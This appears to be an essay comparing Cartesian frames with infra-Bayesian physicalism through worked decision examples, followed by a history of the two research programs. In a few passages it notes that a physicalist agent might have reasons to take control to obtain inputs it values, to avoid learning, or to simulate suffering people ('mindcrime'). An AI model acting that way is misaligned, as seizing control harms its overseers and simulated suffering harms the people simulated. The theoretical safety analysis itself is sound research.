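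The last reply is to accept the principle and its consequences. Kosoy has since suggested ways to make this easier. One is that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how many computations can ever run. If an agent values only some computations, running any others leaves less room for those, so it has a reason to avoid creating misery even though misery carries no penalty. But this reason disappears when there is room to spare, and it doesn't help the agent choose between a world of pure misery and an empty one. A stranger suggestion is that people are confused about hell, and that only a person's best-off future copy matters to them. Someone who suffered a fate worse than death would then experience only the fate of a "dead copy".

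In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel also consider how much harm the principle would do in practice. They imagine an AI system that learns its user's loss function for a cellular automaton like the Game of Life and then minimizes the physicalist version of it. The system could go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and a future the user considers even worse, but they argue that something must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. It could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, because only the best of them would count. Kosoy and Appel see little incentive for this with a single user. But with several users, the system might create a separate world for each, and one user's world could contain atrocities against another. They conclude that the misalignment might not be egregious, and add that they may have overlooked other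 failures.

About a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew of still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", but physicalism remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

### Pessimism about unseen copies

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) argues that the problem arises even without physicalism. It assumes only that the agent is infra-Bayesian and that the badness of torturing exact copies of a person in exactly the same way grows less than proportionally with the number of copies. Under physicalism, a second identical computation adds nothing, which is the strongest form of this second assumption.

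Suppose such an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent plans for the worst about everything it has no information on, so it assumes that unobserved places, such as the insides of quarks, are already full of tiny copies of the same torture. If $n$ copies are as bad as missing $1{,}000{,}000\sqrt{n}$ ice creams, the first copy is as bad as missing a million. But if there are already a trillion copies, one more is only as bad as missing about $1{,}000{,}000 / (2\sqrt{10^{12}}) = 0.5$ ice creams. The agent doesn't assume that the quarks also contain copies of the ice cream, because that would be good news. The child's ice cream therefore keeps its full value, and the agent accepts the bargain.

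An ordinary Bayesian who worried about hidden copies would have no reason to expect more torture than ice cream, and would refuse. The infra-Bayesian would also refuse if every copy counted equally, but physicalism would then need a different account of copies. The post also objects to relying on limited room to prevent suffering.

A reply under the post, evidently by Kosoy, points out that the argument works only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be happening out of sight. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can rule that out, but physicalism allows it because doing so gives hypotheses convenient properties when the world is redescribed in finer detail. Kosoy conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but it is unknown whether they are necessary. The reply seems a fair answer for infra-Bayesianism in general, but it leaves the argument intact for the 2021 version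 of physicalism, because the bridge transform builds in exactly this uncertainty.

Another commenter objects to planning for the worst in places that are already terrible. Random interference usually makes a city or a human body worse, but it would probably improve a world designed to maximize suffering, just as meteorites landing at random on a minefield would leave it safer. The commenter suggests assigning zero value to what complete randomness would produce, and assuming that unknown forces push everything towards that level instead of towards the worst. The proposal is a sketch, and the commenter did not know how it would affect the theory's proofs.

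### Giving up the principle

Kosoy and Appel's list of open problems now includes a note that there appear to be ways around the principle. The main one is the conservative bridge transform, which in effect treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must be.

This lets an agent care about whether a program runs. In the earlier example of a program that tortures someone, the program counts as not running if nothing in physics depends on its unknown output, and the loss is 0. If the agent runs it, the loss is 10. The agent now has a reason not to run it, and can rank a world of misery below an empty one.

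Kosoy's new condition on hypotheses drops the old requirement that every program might be running. It requires, among other things, that if two programs are logically equivalent, either both run or neither does. Hypotheses that satisfy the condition can be mixed, or combined by keeping only the possibilities they share, and the result still satisfies it. The second operation did not preserve the old requirement. A selfish agent can also weigh its copies in more ways. For instance, it could minimize the loss of its worst-off copy. The monotonicity principle forbids this because, under this rule, adding a miserable copy would make things worse.

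The conservative transform does not preserve refinement. Under the original transform, an agent's worst-case loss never rises as it becomes surer about mathematics or physics, but under the conservative transform it can. If the agent learns that the torture program returns 0, the program counts as running, and the loss rises from 0 to 10. This is less strange than it looks, because for most complicated programs there is no way to find the exact output without running the program or something equivalent to it. Still, the possibility of a higher loss gives the agent a reason to avoid learning.

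*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents this partly as an advantage. "Mindcrime" is AI researchers' term for the harm an AI system might do by simulating suffering people in its reasoning. A physicalist agent doesn't care whether a computation runs in a brain, in a supercomputer or in the agent itself, so if it disvalues a person's suffering, it also disvalues simulating that suffering. It can still use rough reasoning to narrow down how the person would respond, as long as it doesn't compute the exact response. Under the monotonicity principle, an agent has no reason to avoid any simulation. A footnote acknowledges that avoiding mindcrime could interfere with learning, and suggests letting the agent ignore the harm if the simulation stays on a single trusted computer.

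Kosoy thinks the principle still expresses something true about learning. Even in the new version, an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that it isn't, since the program might be running somewhere the agent hasn't looked. This limits the guarantees anyone could prove. The conservative transform also leaves some safety problems unsolved. Debaters can now have opposed interests, but an agent that values running on certain inputs still has a reason to take control and supply them.

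Kosoy concluded that physicalism makes most safety proposals more dangerous unless the AI system learns what its users value. In 2022 she proposed a method of this kind, called PreDCA, which she later developed under the name Physicalist Superimitation. The AI system uses its physicalist hypotheses to search the universe for other programs that behave as intelligent agents. Among these it looks for its precursors, the agents whose choices determined whether it would come to exist, and identifies its user among them. The measure of physicalist intelligence scores a program against a given loss function, and the system applies it in reverse to find the loss functions that the user's program is good at minimizing. It then adopts those as its own goal. The method depends on all physicalist agents having losses defined over the same pairs $(y, \alpha)$, since otherwise the system could not adopt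 the goal of a person with different senses and abilities. Monotonicity would also do the most damage here, because a system that could consider only monotonic losses would have to misread any user who thinks some lives are worse than none. In her later review, Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising approach to alignment she knew of and an informal demonstration of what physicalism could do.

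## One example in both formalisms, and what each gives up

Garrabrant's umbrella problem is small enough to work out completely in both theories. The calculations here apply each theory's definitions but are not taken from Garrabrant, Kosoy or Appel.

An agent carries an umbrella ($u$) or doesn't ($n$), and has to choose without seeing the weather. The environment supplies rain ($r$), sun ($s$) or a meteor ($m$) that strikes before the agent is born:

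$$C_4 = \begin{array}{c|ccc} & r & s & m \\ \hline u & ur & us & m \\ n & nr & ns & m \end{array}$$

As in Garrabrant's own meteor frame, every row contains the world $m$, so the agent controls nothing.

### The umbrella as the output of a program

To turn the frame into a physicalist hypothesis, let the two options be the possible outputs of one program, so $\Gamma = \{u, n\}$, and let the five worlds be the physical states. Under total uncertainty about the environment, the hypothesis allows every contribution on the six output-state pairs in the matrix: $(u, ur)$, $(u, us)$, $(u, m)$, $(n, nr)$, $(n, ns)$ and $(n, m)$.

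To apply the swapping test, suppose the state is $ur$ and $\alpha$ contains both outputs. Replacing $u$ with $n$ gives the pair $(n, ur)$, in which the program returns "no umbrella" but the agent is holding one. The hypothesis excludes this pair, so $\alpha$ can only be $\{u\}$. In the meteor state, the same replacement turns one allowed pair into another.

| Physical state | Outputs that could have led to it | Possible $\alpha$ |
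|---|---|---|
| $ur$ or $us$ | $u$ | {u} |
| $nr$ or $ns$ | $n$ | {n} |
| $m$ | $u$ and $n$ | {u}, {n} or {u, n} |

In general, $\alpha$ can be any set that contains the actual output and consists only of options that could have led to the world that occurred. The program must be running in the first four worlds, because the umbrella is a physical record of the choice. The meteor leaves no record, so the choice need not be computed. The original bridge transform allows $\{u, n\}$ in the meteor world, which means the choice isn't computed, but it also allows $\{u\}$ and $\{n\}$. The conservative transform allows only $\{u, n\}$ there, which fits the story better because nobody was born to make the choice.

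In both theories, the answer depends on whether the matrix's two rows have a world in common. An agent with two options controls something exactly when they don't, because control requires one row to lie inside a property and the other outside it. The program is realized in every world under the same condition, since $\alpha$ can be $\{u, n\}$ only in a world that both rows contain. So for a two-option agent under total uncertainty, having any control is equivalent to having a choice that physics always has to compute.

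With more options only half of this survives. If an agent controls a property, some option $a$ guarantees it and some option $b$ rules it out. No world can follow from both, so $\alpha$ never contains both, and every world reveals something about the choice. But every world can reveal something about the choice even if the agent controls nothing. Take three options and two environments, with the worlds numbered:

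$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & e_1 & e_2 \\ \hline a & 1 & 2 \\ b & 2 & 3 \\ c & 3 & 1 \end{array}$$

Any two rows share a world, so there are no controllables. But each world rules out one option, so the program is partially realized in every world. For example, world 1 cannot follow from $b$.

An agent that sees the weather before it chooses has four policies instead of two options. Either "always carry the umbrella" or "carry it exactly when it rains" could have led to the world $ur$, so $\alpha$ can contain both. These two policies differ only when it is sunny. A frame represents the agent's ability to see the weather as a closure condition on its rows. In the physicalist version, the world runs the program on the input "rain" but need not run it on "sun".

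The translation keeps the worlds in each row but loses which column they came from. This is harmless in the umbrella frames, where the worlds record the weather. It matters in the game where Alice and Bob can each press a button and the worlds record only whether anyone did. If someone pressed it, Alice may or may not have, so the transform allows that her choice was never computed. But if Bob did nothing, the button was pressed only because of her choice. The physical state would have to include Bob's move to recover that fact.

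In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post of his series, Garrabrant says the frames that avoid this trouble are worth studying further. He calls them partitions into rectangles, because the entries for each world fill a complete block of rows and columns. If $a \cdot e$ and $a' \cdot e'$ are the same world in such a frame, then $a' \cdot e$ is also that world, so it doesn't matter which column we hold fixed. The umbrella frame is a partition into rectangles, but Alice's frame is not.

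### A meteor with probability one quarter

Suppose the meteor strikes with probability $\tfrac14$ whatever the agent chooses, and the split between rain and sun is unspecified. The program can be unrealized only in the meteor world, so it is unrealized with probability at most $\tfrac14$.

The bound is exact. Consider the distribution

$$\theta(u, \{u, n\}, m) = \tfrac14, \qquad \theta(u, \{u\}, ur) = \tfrac34.$$

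If we leave the outputs unchanged, $\theta$ describes an agent that carries the umbrella and faces either rain or the meteor, which the hypothesis allows. If we replace $u$ with $n$, the test deletes the second term, because $n$ is not in $\{u\}$, and leaves a weight of $\tfrac14$ on $(n, m)$. The hypothesis allows this too, because the meteor is just as likely when the agent leaves its umbrella at home. When rain and sun also have definite probabilities, the result is a case of Kosoy and Appel's formula $1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. Under the conservative transform, every complete distribution gives exactly $\tfrac14$.

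The frame cannot produce this number because it contains no probabilities. One could add them by giving the meteor column a weight of $\tfrac14$, and the chance of a column in which the choice makes no difference would then be $\tfrac14$ too. But the agreement depends on a simple matrix. The lamp that shows red with probability 0.8 if a program returns 0, and with probability 0.3 if it returns 1, is a harder case. A frame for the lamp has two rows, one per output, and four columns, one for each way the colour could depend on the output. Many different weights on the columns fit the same frequencies:

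| How the lamp would respond | Weights, version 1 | Weights, version 2 | Weights, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red for either output | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Red for 0, green for 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Green for 0, red for 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Green for either output | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Chance that the output makes no difference | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

We cannot tell these versions apart from frequencies alone, because nobody sees what the lamp would have shown for the other output on the same occasion. A modeller who uses a weighted frame must pick one anyway. The physicalist hypothesis contains only the two frequencies, and the bridge transform returns 0.5, the largest figure that any set of weights allows. Physicalism has the advantage of needing less information, but its answer is only an upper limit, which is well above the true figure if version 3 is correct.

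### A second copy in another town

Now drop the weather and the meteor, and suppose that someone in another town faces the same choice about an umbrella. Write $un$ for the world in which our agent carries one and the other person doesn't. The other person may be running the same program as our agent, and a single frame can list the possibilities:

$$\begin{array}{c|ccc} & \text{other carries} & \text{other doesn't} & \text{other does the same} \\ \hline u & uu & un & uu \\ n & nu & nn & nn \end{array}$$

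If we assume one of the first two columns, the other person is part of the environment, and our agent controls only its own umbrella. If we assume the last column, our agent controls both umbrellas at once, so the copy is in effect part of the agent. A frame with four rows and one column, in which the agent sets the two umbrellas separately, is equally legitimate.

In Garrabrant's calculus, the agent that treats the other person as environment is one member of the four-option team, and the agent that moves both umbrellas together is the same team after it commits to matching. No morphism connects the frames of these two smaller agents in either direction, so neither agent can stand in for the other. The calculus gives no reason to use one frame rather than another.

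The choice of frame can decide what the agent ought to do. Suppose that each person's umbrella ends up in the other's hands, so that carrying one costs a loss of 1 and having none to use costs a loss of 3. Our agent's losses are then

$$\begin{array}{c|ccc} & \text{other carries} & \text{other doesn't} & \text{other does the same} \\ \hline u & 1 & 4 & 1 \\ n & 0 & 3 & 3 \end{array}$$

Leaving the umbrella at home is better by 1 in each of the first two columns, and carrying it is better by 2 in the last. An agent that gave the last column a weight of more than one third would carry its umbrella. The theory of frames doesn't specify that weight, but anyone who wants one can add it.

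Garrabrant and colleagues introduce decision matrices with Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure. An agent can take just an opaque box, or take both it and a second box that holds a small sum. A predictor has put money in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The matrix has two rows, for taking one box or both, and two columns, for whether the opaque box contains money. In each column, taking both boxes pays more. If the predictor works by running the agent's program and never errs, one could equally draw a single column in which taking one box leads to the money and taking both leads to an empty opaque box. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example only to explain what a matrix is and don't recommend either choice.

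A physicalist agent has to settle the matter with its hypotheses. On one hypothesis, both umbrellas depend on the output of the agent's program $G$. The only allowed pairs are $(u, uu)$ and $(n, nn)$, so evaluating the policy "carry" means evaluating a world with two umbrellas, at a loss of 1 instead of 3. On another hypothesis, the other person runs a different program whose output is completely unknown. The worst case is then a loss of 4 for carrying and 3 for not carrying. If the prior gives the shared-program hypothesis a weight $p$, carrying is better when

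$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot 4 \;<\; p \cdot 3 + (1 - p) \cdot 3,$$

which again means $p > \tfrac13$. The threshold is the same as in the weighted frame. The difference is that $p$ now belongs to a claim about the world, that two bodies run one program, and the prior together with what the agent sees determines how much that claim influences its choice.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* classifies this way of choosing as functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting its decision procedure's output everywhere that procedure runs. It adds that a formalism based on causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, would have to be considerably more complicated because it would need an account of time or causes.

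The calculation assumes that both copies have the same memories. If the other copy can see that it is in a different town, its choice is a separate computation, $G(h')$ instead of $G(h)$. The agent selects a whole policy, so it still determines both umbrella choices, but they can now differ, as in the frame for the four-option team. Each frame therefore fits some physical situation: the other person is a stranger with an unrelated program, a copy with identical memories, or a copy with different ones. A physicalist has to work out which situation is real, while a theorist using frames may pick any of them.

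A second copy also changes the meteor calculation. Suppose the copies have the same memories, and each town has its own meteor, which strikes with probability $\tfrac14$ independently of the other. The output goes unrecorded only if both strike, so the program is unrealized with probability at most $\tfrac1{16}$. If nothing is known about how the meteors are related, they might always strike together, and the bound returns to $\tfrac14$. In either case, the corresponding frame, with the copies treated as one agent, has no controllables, because a single column in which both towns are destroyed is enough to rule out any.

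### Free choice and known source code

Garrabrant and colleagues' most basic assumption is that the agent can choose freely among its options. In physicalism, the agent's code determines what it will do, and the agent's ignorance of its own choice takes the place of freedom. This is why the agent in the toy model of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, and why the umbrella hypothesis includes both outputs. In both theories, the modeller puts in the freedom or the ignorance at the start.

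The two assumptions fail in different ways. If an agent in a frame rules out going without an umbrella, we delete the row for that option, which leaves the agent with one. If a physicalist hypothesis rules out the output $n$, the agent treats $n$ as leading to "Nirvana" and assigns it a loss of zero. A frame can therefore include knowledge of what the agent will do, but a physicalist agent must have no such knowledge before it chooses.

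Physicalism also needs a program to look for. That suits an AI system but is awkward for many of the agents people talk about, such as a company or a married couple deciding together whether to take an umbrella. Either can be the agent of a frame as soon as someone lists what they could do, but a physicalist would first have to identify a single program that they are running. The drawback of Garrabrant's freedom to treat anything as an agent is that it extends to the atmosphere as readily as to the couple.

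### Possible worlds and uncertain arithmetic

A frame starts from a set of possible worlds, which makes it hard to represent an agent that hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose an agent can read an eleven-digit number on a card and act on it in any way it likes, so that it observes each digit. Observable properties are closed under logical combination, and whether the number is prime is a logical combination of facts about its digits. So the agent also observes whether the number is prime, even if it doesn't know how to work that out.

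A bet shows that the same problem affects control. The agent is told one particular number and can bet that it is prime or that it is composite. Suppose it is composite. If the frame contains only what is really possible, it has a single column, in which one bet wins and the other loses, so the agent controls whether it wins. That is true in a sense, since the winning bet is available, but it doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which bet that is. The definition of a frame allows us to add a column in which the number is prime, because $W$ can be any set. But that column describes a world that could not exist, and the theory doesn't specify which impossible worlds to include or what happens in them.

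In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant acknowledges the gap: "Extending Cartesian frames to connect up with logical uncertainty is a major open problem." He explains that frames are a very updateless way of describing things because they assume a fixed set of worlds, including those that are never realized. He thinks logical uncertainty fits badly with that assumption.

Physicalism suggests that being updateless is not the obstacle on its own. Kosoy and Appel's agent also chooses a whole policy in advance and never revises its prior, yet it is uncertain about arithmetic from the start. $\Gamma$ includes the impossible cases. For the bet, the primality program returns "yes" in one computational universe and "no" in another, and the agent need not know which is correct. This works because a computational universe need not be a world anyone could live in, and a hypothesis can pair a wrong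 list of outputs with an ordinary physical state.

Garrabrant also describes a case that combines uncertainty about reasoning with uncertainty about time. An agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action, and then has to choose. Its choice determines whether it could have received that proof. Garrabrant wants to treat the decision about how to respond to a proof as coming before the proof in what he calls logical time, and he suspects that the full proof cannot be a true input to the agent. He meant frames as a step towards notions of input flexible enough for this case, but he hadn't worked it out.

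The bridge transform settles part of the problem. A correct proof that $G$ returns $u$ can exist only if $G$ returns $u$, so a physical state that contains the proof fixes the output. The program is realized as soon as the proof is written down, whether or not the agent has started to deliberate. This avoids the question of what comes first, because $\alpha$ has no order in time. The transform doesn't explain how the agent should reason once it has read the proof, which is what troubled Garrabrant.

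### Beliefs, values and the terms of the description

Frames include neither beliefs nor preferences. Garrabrant thought both could be added later, and Garrabrant and colleagues present the omission as an advantage for studying groups. Philosophers have argued that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and vice versa. One way to investigate this is to call a group rational if all its members succeed, but then the group itself never acts. A frame gives the group its own options, so the same standard, such as maximizing expected utility, can apply to the group and to each member.

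They contrast this with social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. In Arrow's theorem, its best-known result, the members and the group all rank the same alternatives. In a frame, what the group can do may differ from what any member can do, as with the button that the team controls and neither Alice nor Bob does. But once the options are specified, somebody still has to supply the utilities and probabilities before anyone can apply the standard, and the theory doesn't restrict or guide that choice.

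Describing a physicalist agent requires a prior over hypotheses and a loss defined on computations. In return, the formalism always determines what the agent should do. A natural form of the prior is still missing, and in the original theory the loss must also obey the monotonicity principle. A loss that refers to an umbrella in another town must refer to a program whose output determines whether the umbrella is there. This was easy in the two-town example because a program controlled each umbrella. For an umbrella that somebody forgot on a bench, the agent would need a program that simulates umbrellas and benches.

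The theories also differ in how they handle a change in the level of detail. Garrabrant and colleagues connect frames with a problem from the statistician Leonard Savage, who noted that people make decisions in a "small world" that leaves out most facts. He asked what guarantees that the best act there is also the best in a larger, more detailed world. With frames, we can state precisely how the two descriptions are related, and an agent controls the same coarse properties in both. But the theory of frames doesn't include preferences, so it cannot be used to determine whether the best act stays the best.

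Physicalism has a partial answer. Under the original bridge transform, adding detail to the physical states never raises a policy's worst-case loss. This does not establish Savage's guarantee, because the losses of two policies can fall by different amounts, reversing the policies' ranking. But a policy that was acceptable on the coarse description remains acceptable on the fine one.

Both theories become harder to compute with as the examples grow. Garrabrant asked whether deciding if a morphism exists between two frames is NP-complete. If it is, a fast general method is unlikely to exist. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the number of possible sets $\alpha$ grows extremely quickly. One program with two outputs has three non-empty sets, as in the umbrella case, while five such programs have 32 computational universes and more than four billion sets. Kosoy and Appel left the computational complexity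 of the bridge transform as an open question.

### What the theorems establish

Most theorems about frames are structural identities or inclusions. They hold for every matrix, whatever its entries mean, and they connect one description with another: several definitions of observability pick out the same properties, and every subagent comes from a commitment followed by a division into a team. *Time in Cartesian Frames* adds a result about agents that persist. Let $U$ be a partition of the worlds by what has happened up to some time, and let $V$ be the finer partition for a later time. If $\mathrm{External}_U(C)$ is the frame that results from externalizing everything $U$ records, then

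$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{Ctrl}(\mathrm{External}_V(C)) &\subseteq \mathrm{Ctrl}(\mathrm{External}_U(C)), \\ \mathrm{Obs}(\mathrm{External}_V(C)) &\supseteq \mathrm{Obs}(\mathrm{External}_U(C)). \end{aligned}$$

An agent loses control and gains observations as time passes. It loses control because the later agent is one member of a team that makes up the earlier agent, and the team can guarantee anything that this member can guarantee regardless of what its teammates do. The theorem applies to every agent, however well it chooses, because it doesn't refer to the agent's choices.

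Most of Kosoy and Appel's theorems check that a new definition behaves as it should. The bridge transform doesn't change what the agent believes about programs and physics, and the physicalist loss agrees with the ordinary one where there is a boundary. Kosoy and Appel also prove that if one program's output is a function of another's, we get the same result whether we include that output in the calculation or work it out afterwards. So in the two-town case, it makes no difference whether we list the copy's program separately and require the outputs to match, or list one program that moves both umbrellas. Garrabrant's rule that duplicate rows don't count does a similar job for frames.

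Results of this kind can show that a definition is coherent without showing that it is the right one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the basic properties it proves as unsurprising, and as only weak evidence that its hypotheses are a natural concept.

Neither theory has a theorem showing that its agents do well. Physicalism needs one, but frames don't, because their agents aren't trying to do anything. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that regret bounds, which nobody has yet proved for physicalism, could even provide a rigorous definition of what makes an algorithm an agent. Such a definition would distinguish a person choosing an umbrella from an atmosphere "choosing" to trap sunlight, a distinction that frames leave open.

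### Rivals, or answers to different questions

The theories can reasonably be called rivals. Garrabrant meant frames to supersede the cybernetic agent model, and Kosoy and Appel meant physicalism to replace it entirely. Kosoy and Garrabrant also disagree about whether the world has a privileged description. Kosoy says that physicalism deals with changes of theory by taking facts about computations as the correct terms for describing what matters. Garrabrant doubts that the world has a single true set of variables.

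In the two-town case this becomes a practical disagreement. If the other person is running the agent's program with the same memories, a physicalist must regard the frame that puts that person in the environment as a mistake that leads to a loss of 3 instead of 1. Garrabrant's theory has no category for such a mistake, because any function from pairs of options to worlds is a frame.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers an argument that would favour physicalism if the two approaches were competing. The theory was built mainly to stop agents from treating their own inputs as more fundamental than the laws of physics, but it also seems to help with other problems, including embedded agency, values about unobserved things and reasoning about one's own existence. An arbitrary solution to the original problem would probably not do that, so the post presents this as a sign of some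 deeper truth. The argument has some force, but the problems are not independent. Most of them arise from giving the agent's actions and observations a special status, so we should expect any theory that removes that status to bear on them all. The claimed solutions are also largely informal, which makes it easier to add to the list than if each required a theorem.

The other reading is that the two theories are complementary, because a frame records an agent's options and a physicalist hypothesis gives a reason to record those options and not others. The umbrella calculation supports this reading. The bridge transform used only the frame's record of which options could have led to which worlds, and it returned which parts of the choice the world has to compute. In the two-town case, each physical hypothesis picked out a frame that Garrabrant's theory already contained. His operations then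 described relations between the resulting agents that physicalism has no terms for.

This second reading fits the mathematics better. The theory of frames doesn't rank actions, so putting the copy in the environment is an error only when somebody uses that frame to make a decision. Physicalism conflicts with the further claim that no fact about the world ever makes one division into agent and environment better than another, but the theory of frames doesn't need that claim. Combining the two formalisms would still take more than the translation used for the umbrella example. A physicalist agent can be unsure whether its neighbour's program always gives the same output as its own, and that can be a question of pure mathematics. A frame can have a column for each answer, but one of those columns is logically impossible, and the theory of frames doesn't cover such columns.

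## Why the two programs rarely engaged each other

Garrabrant, Kosoy and Appel worked on the same problem at about the same time, and MIRI supported both Garrabrant and Kosoy. But there is no known published exchange in which Garrabrant discusses infra-Bayesian physicalism, or in which Kosoy or Appel compares it with Cartesian frames or factored sets. They may have discussed the subject in private or in a hard-to-find comment thread.

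### The contact on record

Appel is the clearest link between the two programs. In the first post on frames, Garrabrant thanks twelve people, including Appel but not Kosoy, for conversations that helped him. While Garrabrant was publishing the series, Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, ran a reading group on it. Appel therefore knew frames well enough to guide other people through them about a year before he and Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism.

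By then he was also working with Kosoy. In March, AXRP (2021) released an interview in which she explained infra-Bayesianism, a framework the episode's introduction credits to both of them. Three months later the podcast interviewed Garrabrant about factored sets.

Kosoy and Appel open the physicalism post with AIXI, which they treat as the standard model of an ideal agent. The post does not appear to discuss frames, although Garrabrant had also proposed them as a replacement for the model behind AIXI. In a later interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described the wider field of research on the foundations of agency, including MIRI's older models based on mathematical proof and Garrabrant's logical induction, an earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Her example from Garrabrant's work was about belief and learning, which frames leave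 out. She then described her own program, the learning-theoretic agenda, which starts from AIXI and tries to add what it lacks.

### An argument about logical induction

In comments on a post about counterfactuals, Kosoy did argue at length with Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, about how infra-Bayesianism relates to logical induction.

A logical inductor treats its beliefs as prices in a market, and counts as rational if no trader of a certain kind can exploit those prices without limit. Demski suggested that logical induction and infra-Bayesianism extend ordinary Bayesian reasoning in separate directions. Logical induction lets an agent change its mind by thinking longer, without new evidence, and infra-Bayesianism lets it decline to commit to a single probability. He thought a complete theory should do both, and that it might resemble a market with different prices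 for buying and selling, where the gap between them would express the agent's Knightian uncertainty. For example, an agent might pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, but refuse to sell one for less than 60 cents.

Kosoy questioned the standard, asking why an agent should care about being exploited by traders who could not exist in its environment. In her view, beliefs matter only because they help an agent act. She also had a different way to represent a change of mind that comes from thinking. An agent, physicalist or not, can have a computer and learn from what its programs return, so a new opinion about physics can be a response to mathematical evidence.

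They also disagreed about human values. Demski thought that people's preferences can legitimately change through deliberation, as when someone sleeps on a decision and wakes up with a firmer view but no new information. Kosoy found it fairly easy to imagine that she had a fixed utility function, apart from some inconsistency in how she weighed the future, and could entertain the idea that philosophical deliberation is a show people put on for strategic reasons. She said that a theory that had all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of goals would convince her. Demski conceded that logical induction was not that theory, but he suspected that a broader theory would contain both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism.

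This exchange suggests that the two groups could follow each other's work. They argued in detail about how an agent should revise its beliefs and what it can value, questions that both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism address. A Cartesian frame contains neither beliefs nor values, so it had little bearing on that argument.

### Aims and mathematics

None of the researchers is known to have explained the lack of engagement, so any account of it is an inference.

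Garrabrant says his main motivation is to reduce existential risk, and his main strategy is to develop a theory of agents embedded in their environment. Kosoy also wants a mathematical theory of agents, for the same reason, but the two differed over what such a theory has to explain first.

In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, the June 2021 AXRP episode, Garrabrant told Filan that Demski was building on logical induction. Garrabrant felt that logical induction rested on a notion of time, which he did not yet understand, so he wanted to go back and rebuild from there. The same complaint would apply to regret bounds, because they compare losses over a series of steps whose order they take for granted. He also said that he did not plan to work much with probability in future, whereas every physicalist hypothesis is built from probabilities. Kosoy told Petillo that she endorses the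 hypothesis that learning captures most of what matters about thinking, and by that standard a theory of an agent's options leaves out the main subject, learning.

This explanation is good but incomplete, because the two programs' problems overlapped. Garrabrant told Filan that he became dissatisfied with Pearl's causal diagrams partly because of agents that other agents simulate. A diagram of such a case has to repeat the same structure in several places, with no good way to show that these are copies. When Filan raised Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant said that if the predictor is always right, one thing, "what you do", influences both how the predictor fills the boxes and which boxes you take. A physicalist would say that the contents of the boxes and the choice both depend on the output of one program. Kosoy and Appel published a formal treatment of such cases a few months later, and it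 would have been natural for either side to compare the two approaches.

Garrabrant's and Kosoy's mathematical training may have influenced which problems each found tractable. Garrabrant's doctorate was in combinatorics, and he was looking for combinatorial structure in frames and factored sets. Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked in the software industry for many years, mostly on computer vision. She became interested in the subject after finding papers by Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber on general AI, which helps explain why she starts from AIXI. But the difference between category theory and convex sets is a weak explanation for why the programs rarely engaged each other, since Appel could work with both.

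### A year of working alone

Garrabrant was also moving away from frames before infra-Bayesian physicalism was published. A frame assumes that any of the agent's options can be combined with any of the environment's, so that together they form a product. He told Filan that he was dissatisfied with taking this for granted, and that trying to derive it led him to factored sets. He presented factored sets in May 2021 and had been working on them for months when Kosoy and Appel published their theory late that year.

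This helps explain why Garrabrant did not respond to physicalism on behalf of the frames program. It doesn't explain why Kosoy and Appel did not discuss frames, which had been public for a year, or why neither side compared the two approaches later.

The evidence is more direct for Garrabrant, who told Filan that he had been thinking mostly by himself for the past year and that this had been good for him. He said he had previously made the mistake of averaging his opinions about what to think about with those of the people around him, which had a dampening effect. He was keeping some distance even from colleagues who shared his background, so it is unsurprising that he did not take up a long and technical theory from another program. But he also said he might want to go back to working with others, and the interview took place before infra-Bayesian physicalism appeared, so his working alone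 at the time cannot explain the years that followed.

### A theory that few people could read

Many of the comments on the physicalism post are about how hard it is to understand. One reader came to it through an interest in naturalized induction, but was too confused about infra-Bayesianism to comment on the substance. Simple examples had given this reader plenty of intuition for ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but the reader had found nothing similar for the new theory. Someone replied that Appel was working on a textbook, which prompted another reader to worry that he and Kosoy kept overestimating how much complexity their audience could handle, and to ask whether Appel was testing his explanations on people with different backgrounds. Someone else, who had forgotten what most of the notation meant soon after reading the definitions, asked Kosoy to explain the monotonicity principle without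 symbols. She gave a short explanation and pointed to the post's sections on notation.

Specialists also had trouble understanding Kosoy's work. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls her "a deep fountain of knowledge and insights" but says he found parts of her view hard to understand, partly because of how she explains it and partly because they start from different basic assumptions. In another discussion, a forum user asked one of the founders of the field for an opinion on infra-Bayesianism, because very few people seemed able to evaluate Kosoy's claims. The user had the impression that few people had discussed the theory, though those who had seemed impressed.

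Frames were easier to approach. Garrabrant gave two online talks and held office hours on four Sundays while the series was coming out. The moderator who promoted the first post thought that frames dealt with the confusions of embedded agency far better than the cybernetic model. In a later review, he wrote that he had not understood the idea the first few times he read the mathematics, and did so only after seeing some examples. He then found it useful outside research, for thinking about which facts in his own life he was wrongly treating as fixed.

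Rohin Shah judges foundational theories partly by whether their main results can be explained without heavy notation, and he thought Cartesian frames did very well by that standard. He skipped most of the proofs but could still reconstruct convincing informal arguments for many of the theorems. One exception was the general definition of a subagent, which he left out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive.

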